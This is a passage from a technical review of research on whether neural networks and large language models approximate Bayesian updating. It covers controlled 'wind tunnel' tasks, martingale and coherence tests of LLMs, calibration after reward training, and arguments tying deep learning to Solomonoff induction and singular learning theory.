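Good scores also don't show how closely TabPFN approximates Bayesian inference, because nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for its prior. By default, TabPFN-3 averages its predictions over eight reordered and rescaled versions of each table, which suggests that the approximation is imperfect. Reordering wouldn't improve exact Bayesian predictions under a prior that treats all rows and columns alike, though rescaling might still help if the prior were wrong.

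### Tests against a known posterior

Measuring how closely a network matches ideal Bayesian prediction requires tasks simple enough to have an exact answer. Agarwal and colleagues call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". They used the secret-pairing task from the first section and several others to find out which kinds of Bayesian calculation each type of network can learn.

One uses a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. Every sequence has its own random probabilities, which the network receives at the start. If $b_t(j)$ is the probability of being in state $j$ after $t$ symbols, the exact update is

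$$b_t(j) \propto E_j(x_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

The sum moves the old beliefs forward, using the chance $T_{ij}$ of passing from state $i$ to state $j$. Multiplying by $E_j(x_t)$, the chance that state $j$ produces the new symbol $x_t$, then adjusts them for the evidence. This update is harder than counting coin tosses because the hidden state keeps changing, so old evidence gradually becomes less useful.

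In the third task, the network receives 16 pairs of symbols and then must give the partner of one symbol. This requires finding a particular earlier item, but not weighing evidence. The table gives the average error in the forecast's uncertainty for the first two tasks and the share of correct answers for the third. Mamba is a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the current input.

| Network | Secret pairing | Hidden states | Finding a partner |
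|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain layered network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance level |

The LSTM did well when a running list of used symbols was enough, which fits the earlier results with coins. On the hidden-state task, it did no better than a plain layered network. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's design, but they used the same training settings for every network type on a given task, so other settings might have helped the LSTM. The ranking also depends on the task, since Mamba beat the transformer on the hidden-state task.

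Two forecasts can be equally uncertain and still disagree, as 70% heads and 70% tails do. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the transformers' full distributions with the Bayesian ones on the first two tasks. The average divergence was about a thousandth of a bit or less. On a regression task with continuous weights, the transformer's forecasts were less exact but still about six times as close to the Bayesian answer as a plain network's.

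A transformer tuned for the hidden-state task had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length used in training. On sequences two and a half times as long, the error was 0.029 bits, almost 400 times as large. This is still small, so the network had learned something close to a general update rule, but with an exact rule the error would not have grown. A version trained without attention in the last two layers had an error of 1.79 bits on the longer sequences.

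### Choosing between kinds of rule

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) added the kind of model comparison that involves MacKay's Occam factor. Half of their sequences pair the numbers 0 to 15 by one of 16 shifts, such as adding 5 and starting again from 0 after 15. The rest use one of about 20 trillion arbitrary one-to-one pairings.

Any first pair fits some shift, so it favours neither kind. If the second pair fits the same shift, the odds in favour of a shift rise to 15 to 1, because an arbitrary pairing would produce that match only one time in 15. A third matching pair raises the odds to 210 to 1, which is a probability of 0.995. The correct forecast for the next number then has an uncertainty of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a learner that only rules out used numbers.

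A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this comparison with an average error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million weights reduced the error to 0.005 bits. When a pair broke the pattern, the smaller model's uncertainty jumped immediately, as it should under the exact posterior.

The researchers then relabelled the numbers at random in every sequence and put a key to the labels at the beginning. This would not affect a Bayesian predictor, because the key restores all the information. The transformer's error was 1.28 bits, and a version with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits. Training a mid-sized model more than three times as long did not help either. When the labels stayed the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits.

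A model trained only to read the key soon got every answer right, but a model that had to read the key and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6% by guessing. The theorem about log loss still describes the best predictor for these sequences, but gradient descent did not find it. More weights made almost no difference, so the likely obstacle is the search for good weights, though a different network design or training order might overcome it.

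Random labels did not impair performance on a rule that does not involve arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues replaced the shifts with pairings, in which if A maps to B, then B maps to A. To recognise such a rule, a network only has to detect when a symbol that appeared earlier as an answer reappears as a question. The error was about 0.01 bits with or without random labels. Transformers could also distinguish these pairings from cycles of three symbols, a comparison in which neither kind of rule is a special case of the other.

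### Memorised tasks and general rules

The wind-tunnel experiments use so many tasks that memorising them is impossible. With fewer tasks, either the list of tasks seen in training or the wider distribution they came from is a reasonable prior. The best predictor for the training data uses the list as its prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which prior transformers follow.

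Each of their tasks is a list $w$ of eight random numbers. The network receives up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ and noisy outputs $y = w\cdot x + \text{noise}$, and predicts the next output. A Bayesian who knows the $M$ training tasks averages them, giving task $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A Bayesian who knows only that the tasks come from a Gaussian distribution uses ridge regression, $\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ and $y$ hold the examples so far. The first does better on the training tasks, and the second does better on new ones.

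With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first Bayesian, the memorising predictor, and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the transformer's predictions approached those of ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor's did. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor, while above it, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though every training sequence still came from the fixed list of tasks.

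Such a network solves new tasks well because it has not minimised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues call its learning non-Bayesian, which is correct if the prior is the list of training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian prediction, with the Gaussian prior from which they drew the list. They defined that prior before training rather than choosing it afterwards to fit the results. The experiment undermines the simple use of the log-loss argument, or its counterpart for squared error, to predict which prior a network's predictions will match.

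A preference for simple functions is one plausible explanation. The ridge formula is short, while a list of 32,768 tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, a large share of what a network with roughly 1.6 million weights could store. Raventós and colleagues found that a smaller network had a much lower threshold, at around 2,900 tasks, and that stronger weight decay also lowered it. Both results fit this explanation, because a long list is harder to store with a smaller network or stronger weight decay.

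Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues developed the idea in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They treated the memorising and general predictors as two hypotheses about the training data. The general predictor starts with a higher prior because it is simpler, and the memorising predictor gains support as training continues because it fits the data better. Averaging the two with these changing weights closely reproduced transformers' outputs throughout training and explained why some networks first generalise and later memorise. The researchers fitted a few parameters to the networks' behaviour, so the close match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. It still suggests that a second level of Bayesian reasoning can describe some departures from the Bayesian answer for a network's training tasks.

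### Giving a network a chosen prior

If the training tasks largely determine the prior, a researcher can give a network a particular prior by choosing its tasks. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They started from a Bayesian model of how people learn patterns in language. Its prior favours short rules for building strings of symbols, such as repeating a symbol any number of times or nesting one pattern inside another.

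They drew thousands of artificial languages from this prior and used them to find good initial weights for an LSTM. For each language, the LSTM starts from the shared initial weights $w$ and takes some ordinary training steps on a few strings. With a single step, this gives

$$w' = w - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{few strings}}(w)$$

The outer training then adjusts $w$ to lower the loss of $w'$ on other strings from the same language. This produces initial weights from which the network can learn a new task well with little training. Unlike TabPFN, this network changes its weights when it learns a new task, so its prior is in the initial weights.

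The LSTM then needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model to learn new artificial languages, and far fewer than an LSTM with ordinary random weights. It learned each language within minutes, whereas the Bayesian model could take days. This is good evidence that a network can acquire a useful prior from examples, but the researchers compared what the two systems learned, not their full posteriors. They also trained the network on millions of words of English, far too many for the Bayesian model. The installed prior improved its predictions only slightly over those of an ordinary LSTM, which is roughly what one would expect from Bayes' rule when data are plentiful.

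## 2023 to 2026: Whether large language models update as Bayes' rule requires

McCoy and Griffiths knew roughly what prior their network had because they had chosen its training tasks. Nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on much of the web, so researchers mostly test whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, as any Bayesian's would be, or whether its updates match its own likelihoods.

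The result also depends on which output researchers test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but it can also write out a probability when asked or choose an action, such as a move in a game. A model may pass a test on one of these outputs and fail the same test on another.

### The martingale test

Suppose a learner starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees three heads and one tail. It forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. It then makes up the next two tosses, drawing each from its own forecast and treating the result as real data.

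| Made-up tosses | Chance of making them up | Next forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 10/21 | 3/4 |
| heads, tails | 4/21 | 5/8 |
| tails, heads | 4/21 | 5/8 |
| tails, tails | 3/21 | 1/2 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is again 2/3, as the martingale property requires, because made-up tosses contain no new information about the coin. For data $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ and every $k \ge 1$, the property is

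$$P(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\ldots,Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)$$

If a made-up head instead raised the forecast of heads to 0.8 and a made-up tail lowered it to 0.5, the average forecast would rise to 0.7 after one toss, only because the learner had generated some data.

If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant, no prior can justify violating the martingale property. Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that a learner that treats an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable must forecast like a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias, and all such forecasts have the martingale property. A Bayesian who thought the coin was gradually wearing down could violate it, so the test is fair only if there is good reason for the model to treat the data as exchangeable.

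A model that violates the property may still update approximately as Bayes' rule requires. Nothing in a transformer's design enforces the property, and small errors add up as the model takes its own output as input. If it has a 1% chance of error at each toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100.

### Coins, measurements and patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses of a coin, had it generate more, and repeated this many times. They checked whether the averages fell within the range where they would fall 95% of the time if a Bayesian had generated the tosses. In one setting, changing the Bayesian's prior moved the limits of this range by only about 0.0001, so not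 knowing the model's prior mattered little.

When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing on coins with a 30% and a 50% chance of heads. Failures were more common over 100 tosses. The models did worse with numbers from a normal distribution. Given 100 numbers from one with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly when generating 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records, in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

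Falck and colleagues also checked how fast the models' uncertainty shrank. With four times as many tosses, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias should roughly halve. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They are right that the updating is not exactly Bayesian, but the evidence against approximate updating is weaker. A model can fail a test with a narrow accepted range because of a small drift as well as a large one, and most of the models passed the coin test over the shorter run. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often start with a biased estimate of how a coin will land but, given enough tosses, update it roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

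### Drift that settles down

Even networks trained for Bayesian prediction, like those behind TabPFN, do not update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that their uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few generated examples and then held steady. A small early drift is therefore compatible with a good approximation.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the violations in language models. Transformers mark each token with its position, so the order of the examples affects the calculation even when it should not. On this account, a model's forecasts are close to Bayesian when averaged over many orderings, but not for any particular ordering.

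In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers kept in the input. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate chats removed most of the shift. Further training that penalised differences between the model's early and late forecasts also removed most of it.

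However, predictions can settle down without reflecting any outside information. If someone draws from an urn of red and blue balls, each time returning the ball and adding another of the same colour, the chance of drawing red has the martingale property exactly, but the draws carry no information about anything outside the urn. A model that copied the frequencies of its own earlier answers would pass the martingale test in the same way, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such feedback may explain the settling.

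Less drift also did not reliably make the probabilities more accurate. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of answers it gets right. For Llama on the common-sense questions, it was 0.107 when the researchers asked once, 0.197 with repeated answers after five starting answers, and 0.067 when they added the further training. On a set of exam questions, it was 0.246 when they asked once, 0.128 with the repeated answers, and 0.157 with the further training added.

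### Reasoning that entrenches the first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same idea to written reasoning. If a model starts by leaning towards an answer, further reasoning should be as likely, on balance, to weaken that lean as to strengthen it. They had GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and rate the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at successive points. They then fitted a line,

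$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\,b_{\text{before}} + c$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If it is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 moves up by 0.05 more on average than a belief of 0.3 in each step of reasoning.

They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. When a model reasoned on its own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept a scientific paper, and 0.103 for contested opinions from an online debating forum. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075, with no instruction, to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model may have helped with forecasting, where 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from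 zero.

A model could have a positive score without biased reasoning if it hedges in its first sentences and gives its actual estimate later, because its expressed belief would then grow more extreme in the same direction. Higher scores would then not necessarily go with worse forecasts, but He and colleagues found that they did. In their fitted trend, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% at a score of zero, and worse at a score of 0.04. They found no such link for paper reviews, where the accepted answer is itself a matter of opinion.

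### Updates compared with a model's own likelihoods

Bayes' rule also relates quantities that a language model provides directly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used pairs of possible sentence endings $c_1$ and $c_2$, such as two favourite authors, and a piece of evidence $x$, such as a stated taste for social observers. From the probabilities of the tokens, they calculated how much the evidence should change the odds and how much it did:

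$$\text{expected} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \qquad \text{observed} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over 6,460 comparisons. The slope in the last column is the size of the observed updates relative to the expected ones, and it would be 1 if updating were exact.

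| Model family | Billions of weights | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.6 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 15 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 |

Larger models were more consistent, and so were models with higher scores on four of six standard tests of ability. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

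But every model updated too little. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that favoured one author by 8 to 1 according to a model's own likelihoods would typically shift its odds by less than 3 to 1. The coefficient does not penalise this, because halving every update leaves a correlation unchanged. In 2023, Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, possibly because their measure was based on the size of the errors.

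Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and Imran and colleagues found smaller updates where the evidence was an unlikely string of words. The models they tested had completed only the first stage of training and had no more than 15 billion weights, so the trend may not extend to the much larger chatbots people use.

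Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, made a similar comparison using probabilities that models write out. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of the two had performed surgery. Each model gave its priors, likelihoods and posterior, and the posterior was close to what Bayes' rule gives from the other numbers. The test was easy, though, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero, so the surgeon had to be the doctor whatever the prior. The order of the questions still affected Claude's posterior, which was 100% in all 210 trials that began with the likelihoods but had a median of 95% when the likelihoods came last.

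### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

Some of the best evidence for a Bayesian description comes from changing a model's behaviour in two ways. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in the character of, for example, a narcissist, then asked whether it would say various statements typical of that character. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

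They treated the examples as evidence for the character and the steering as a change in its prior probability. Bayes' rule adds these effects in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{character})}{P(\text{no character})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $b=-4$, so that the model initially gives in-character answers 1.8% of the time. Without steering, it reaches even odds after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4, so a small amount of steering can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

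The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Predicting these unseen cases is harder than describing the ones used in the fitting. The group found similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Notably, two such different interventions combine in the way Bayes' rule suggests.

The fit does not show that the models follow Bayes' rule. If the examples were independent pieces of evidence, they would count equally under Bayes' rule, and $\alpha$ would be zero. The researchers introduced $\alpha$ because earlier experiments had shown that later examples count for less. The formula also fitted averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so a single response may differ greatly from the prediction.

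### Long games, and beliefs that models fail to act on

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares what models represent internally with what they write and do. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played a repeated game with two possible moves, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. To estimate the models' internal beliefs, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from a model's activations. In four of five tests, these estimates were more accurate than the model's written answers.

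They then used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to compare each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient for internal beliefs started well above the one for written beliefs, but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 of the other two. Llama's internal updates in the repeated game were about the right size at first but later became too small. A model can therefore look more Bayesian in a short test than it would be in a long negotiation.

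Llama's actions fell further short of the ideal than its beliefs did. In about 95% of the repeated games, it would have earned more by choosing the best move given its internal estimate of the opponent's strategy. Its gain over random play was only about a third of the gain from perfect play. One reason was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better move, but its probabilities were much less decisive when B was better.

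A formula fitted directly to the history of moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as one fitted to the activations. The internal "belief" may therefore be little more than a count of past moves. Such a count is less impressive as inference, but a player could still have earned more by using it. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two possible moves but returned in games with three.

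### What later training does to calibration

The first stage of a language model's training minimises log loss, which rewards probabilities that match real frequencies. Later training with rewards has a different optimum. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model earns one point for each correct answer. If it chooses A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

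Expected reward is highest at $p=1$, whereas log loss is lowest at $p=0.7$. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving its best guess, so its token probabilities no longer show how likely that guess is to be right.

OpenAI reported such a change in GPT-4 in 2023. On a set of exam questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 after the first stage of training to 0.074 after the later stages. Falck and colleagues suggest that later training may also explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

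The information may still be recoverable. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that making all of such a model's token probabilities less extreme by the same factor largely repaired them. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chatbots stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. But good calibration would not make a model Bayesian. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but never updates the forecast on evidence such as clouds.

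### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to teach language models Bayesian updating directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In their main task, a model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred, with new flights in each of five rounds. A Bayesian program that kept a probability for each possible set of preferences, such as caring a lot about price and little about departure time, improved steadily. Ordinary language models improved little after the first round.

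The researchers then trained small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations. This worked better than training them on the recommendations the user preferred, even though the program was often wrong in early rounds. A plausible reason is that its early guesses were sensible given the evidence so far, while the correct answer often depended on preferences the user had not yet revealed.

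The training used only flights, but the skill transferred to recommending hotels and choosing products in a simulated online shop. All three tasks involve working out one person's tastes from a few choices, so the result does not show that the models would also update better on, for example, medical evidence.

### Recent models against an exact posterior

Researchers can also address the problem of the unknown prior by specifying one and measuring how far models depart from it. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer and gave shorter programs more weight. They could then calculate the exact posterior predictive for a program's output after any set of examples. They tested 105 configurations of language models,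 from open models with 0.8 billion weights to frontier systems.

The best configuration answered 92% of the questions correctly. However, of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact posterior than a predictor that assigns equal probability to 0, 1 and the end of the output. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the posterior.

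The models could still be updating correctly from a different prior, because the prompt mentioned a fixed program but not the simple computer or the weights. Ozelim and Zenil therefore added a test that does not depend on their own choice of prior. As with Solomonoff's predictor, a Bayesian that gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of $w$ can lose at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits in total. In 87% of about 24,000 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits, so a Bayesian with the same losses must have given the truth a prior below about one in a thousand. Such a prior is small but not absurd, since guessing evenly among three options nine times in a row would lose 14 bits. The sequences ended by the ninth position, too early to show whether the losses would level off, as a Bayesian's must.

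## 2024 to 2026: The claim that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction

Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers argued for an ambitious form of the Bayesian claim, that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction with relatively little computation. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. An earlier, vaguer version of the idea was that any method that learns successfully must be implicitly Bayesian.

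### Whether everything that works is Bayesian

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that starts with no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits of it. He argues that the mind must have encountered evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction Bayes' rule requires. Otherwise the information would have come from nothing, like a wheel turning with no power source.

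This is a weak requirement. A list of past observations and a network that has memorised its training labels also share information with the world, but both may be useless for predicting something new. Yudkowsky himself warned that knowing a process is Bayesian doesn't help much without knowing how it is Bayesian.

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár (2017), in *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian*, joked that Bayesians take algorithms that work, reinterpret them as approximate Bayesian inference and claim the credit. To do the same for deep learning, he wrote, they needed only a "small, vague claim" about SGD. He proposed that SGD tends to end in broad minima, where, as Hinton and van Camp had argued in 1993, the weights need fewer bits to describe. He called his title a provocative joke, but it points to the real objection that calling a method Bayesian explains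 very little if almost any sensible method is Bayesian under some prior.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, makes the objection precise. Suppose the world could be in any of finitely many states, and each decision rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that, under mild technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises the expected loss for some prior over the states. In the proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses. The points fill a convex region with the admissible rules on its lower edge, and the slopes of a flat surface touching the region at an admissible rule serve as the prior for that rule. With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayesian ones.

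The theorem gives much less than it seems to:

- An admissible rule can be useless. Someone who always estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.3, whatever the tosses, has an admissible rule, because no other rule does as well when 0.3 is correct. The matching prior gives 0.3 a probability of one.
- The prior comes from working backwards from the rule. It may express no reasonable belief, and it may change with the loss function or the number of examples.
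- A typical trained network is not even admissible, because it depends on a random starting point. If two equally likely runs give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average log loss is 0.58 bits. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.7, for a loss of 0.51 bits. The average over all runs therefore beats a single run whenever the runs disagree.

Wald's theorem therefore implies only that some Bayesian rule would do at least as well as an ordinary network. It doesn't help anyone find that rule or run it with the computing power available. The claim about Solomonoff induction is more specific because it comes with a particular prior, which gives shorter programs more weight.

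### How unneeded weights enlarge a solution

The most developed argument for the claim starts from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian models in which some changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. MacKay's Gaussian approximation is unreliable for such models because the weights that fit the data well may form long, intersecting valleys instead of a single bowl.

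Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the prior probability that a weight setting has expected log loss within $\epsilon$ of the best. For small $\epsilon$, it shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If $\lambda$ is small, this probability stays relatively large even when $\epsilon$ is small. The table gives some simple cases, with each weight equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

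| Excess loss | Share of settings within $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2$ (one weight matters) | 1% | ½ |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ (both weights matter separately) | 0.008% | 1 |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$ (only the product matters) | 5.6% | ½ |

The last case arises when a network has an unnecessary hidden unit. If either the weight into the unit or the weight out of it is near zero, the other can be almost anything.

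Watanabe's free-energy formula connects this volume to the marginal likelihood. The free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood of $n$ examples. A setting whose expected loss is within $1/n$ of the best loses only about one unit over all $n$ examples, so it still contributes to the average. Much worse settings contribute almost nothing. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the probability that the best weights give the data, multiplied by $V(1/n)$, which is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking logarithms gives

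$$F_n \approx nL_n + \lambda\log n$$

where $L_n$ is the average training loss at the best weights. The full formula has further terms that grow more slowly.

After $n$ examples, a Bayesian's expected excess loss on the next one is about $\lambda/n$. If the data determine all $k$ weights separately, $\lambda = k/2$. It is smaller when some weights are redundant, so the theory explains how a Bayesian can use a huge network without every weight adding to the expected loss. With a million weights and a million examples, the excess loss would be about 0.5 if the data determined every weight separately, but 0.005 if $\lambda$ were only 5,000.

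### From weight space to program length

Programs show a similar effect. Suppose a computer runs strings of exactly 1,000 bits, all equally likely, and one program needs only the first 100. The other 900 bits can have any values, so a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all the strings begin with that program. For a program that needs 110 bits, the fraction is about a thousandth as large. A uniform prior over long strings therefore already favours short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does.

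Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a matching error bound for Bayesian learning on networks. Take any weight setting $w^*$. Another setting matches it if, for every possible input and label, the two log probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ bits. Let $C(w^*,\epsilon)$ be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of weight space that matches. Over $N$ yes-or-no labels, the Bayesian's total expected log loss is at most

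$$C(w^*,\epsilon) + N\epsilon + (\text{total expected log loss of } w^*)$$

The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's predictor. The Bayesian's probability for the labels is an average over all weight settings. Dropping the terms for all but the matching settings can only lower that average, and each matching setting gives the labels at least $2^{-N\epsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ does. If $C$ is 1,000 bits and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the Bayesian loses at most 1,100 bits more than $w^*$ over a million labels, or about a thousandth of a bit per label.

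The bound holds even when new inputs differ from the old ones, as when a classifier that learned to recognize animals from outdoor photographs starts to receive indoor ones. But it limits only the total, so nearly all of those 1,000 bits could come just after the change. It also assumes that the learner updates on each correct label before making the next prediction. Most networks in use have fixed weights and receive no correct labels, so the bound guarantees little about their predictions.

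Limits on time and memory weaken Solomonoff's guarantee but don't remove it. Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner that runs only programs within a fixed number of steps and amount of memory. The learner is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as every computable predictor, but it still does nearly as well as any program within those limits, losing at most that program's length in bits. This holds even if the true process is too slow to compute.

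The argument has a larger gap between weight-space volume and program length. Showing that networks favour short programs requires showing that every short program takes up a correspondingly large share of weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition would count a family of polynomials as a network. He tried to prove the claim for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can imitate a computer, but had trouble stopping the unused weights from interfering with the calculation. His attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. A factor of two would reduce a 100-bit program's share from $2^{-100}$ to $2^{-200}$.

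A function's share of the weight space also depends on how precisely its weights must be set. A function that needs 60 weights, each correct to within a hundredth of its range, takes up a share of $2^{-399}$. One that needs 100 weights, each correct to within a tenth, takes up $2^{-332}$, a far larger share even though it uses more weights. The prior may therefore favour programs that tolerate imprecise weights over programs that are short.

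Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for the language model Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, whereas storing every weight with 16 bits would take only 0.5 billion, which shows how far volume and length can differ. Their method probably underestimates the volume, which would make the bit count too high, and trained weights may also be unusual under the distribution of initial weights. Either way, the estimate is not evidence that the model is a short program.

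### Evidence that training finds programs

Bushnaq's bound concerns Bayesian learning, so it does not show what gradient descent finds. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) proposes that deep learning searches for simple algorithms that combine small, reusable steps. He presents this as a hypothesis that many researchers already hold informally.

His clearest evidence is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A small transformer learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, training on, say, 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorises those pairs but does no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100%.

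In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, it then combines terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for several whole numbers $k$. All these terms equal one when $c$ is the right answer, and for wrong answers they tend to cancel. Storing the 3,831 training answers would take about 26,000 bits, so the general method is probably much shorter.

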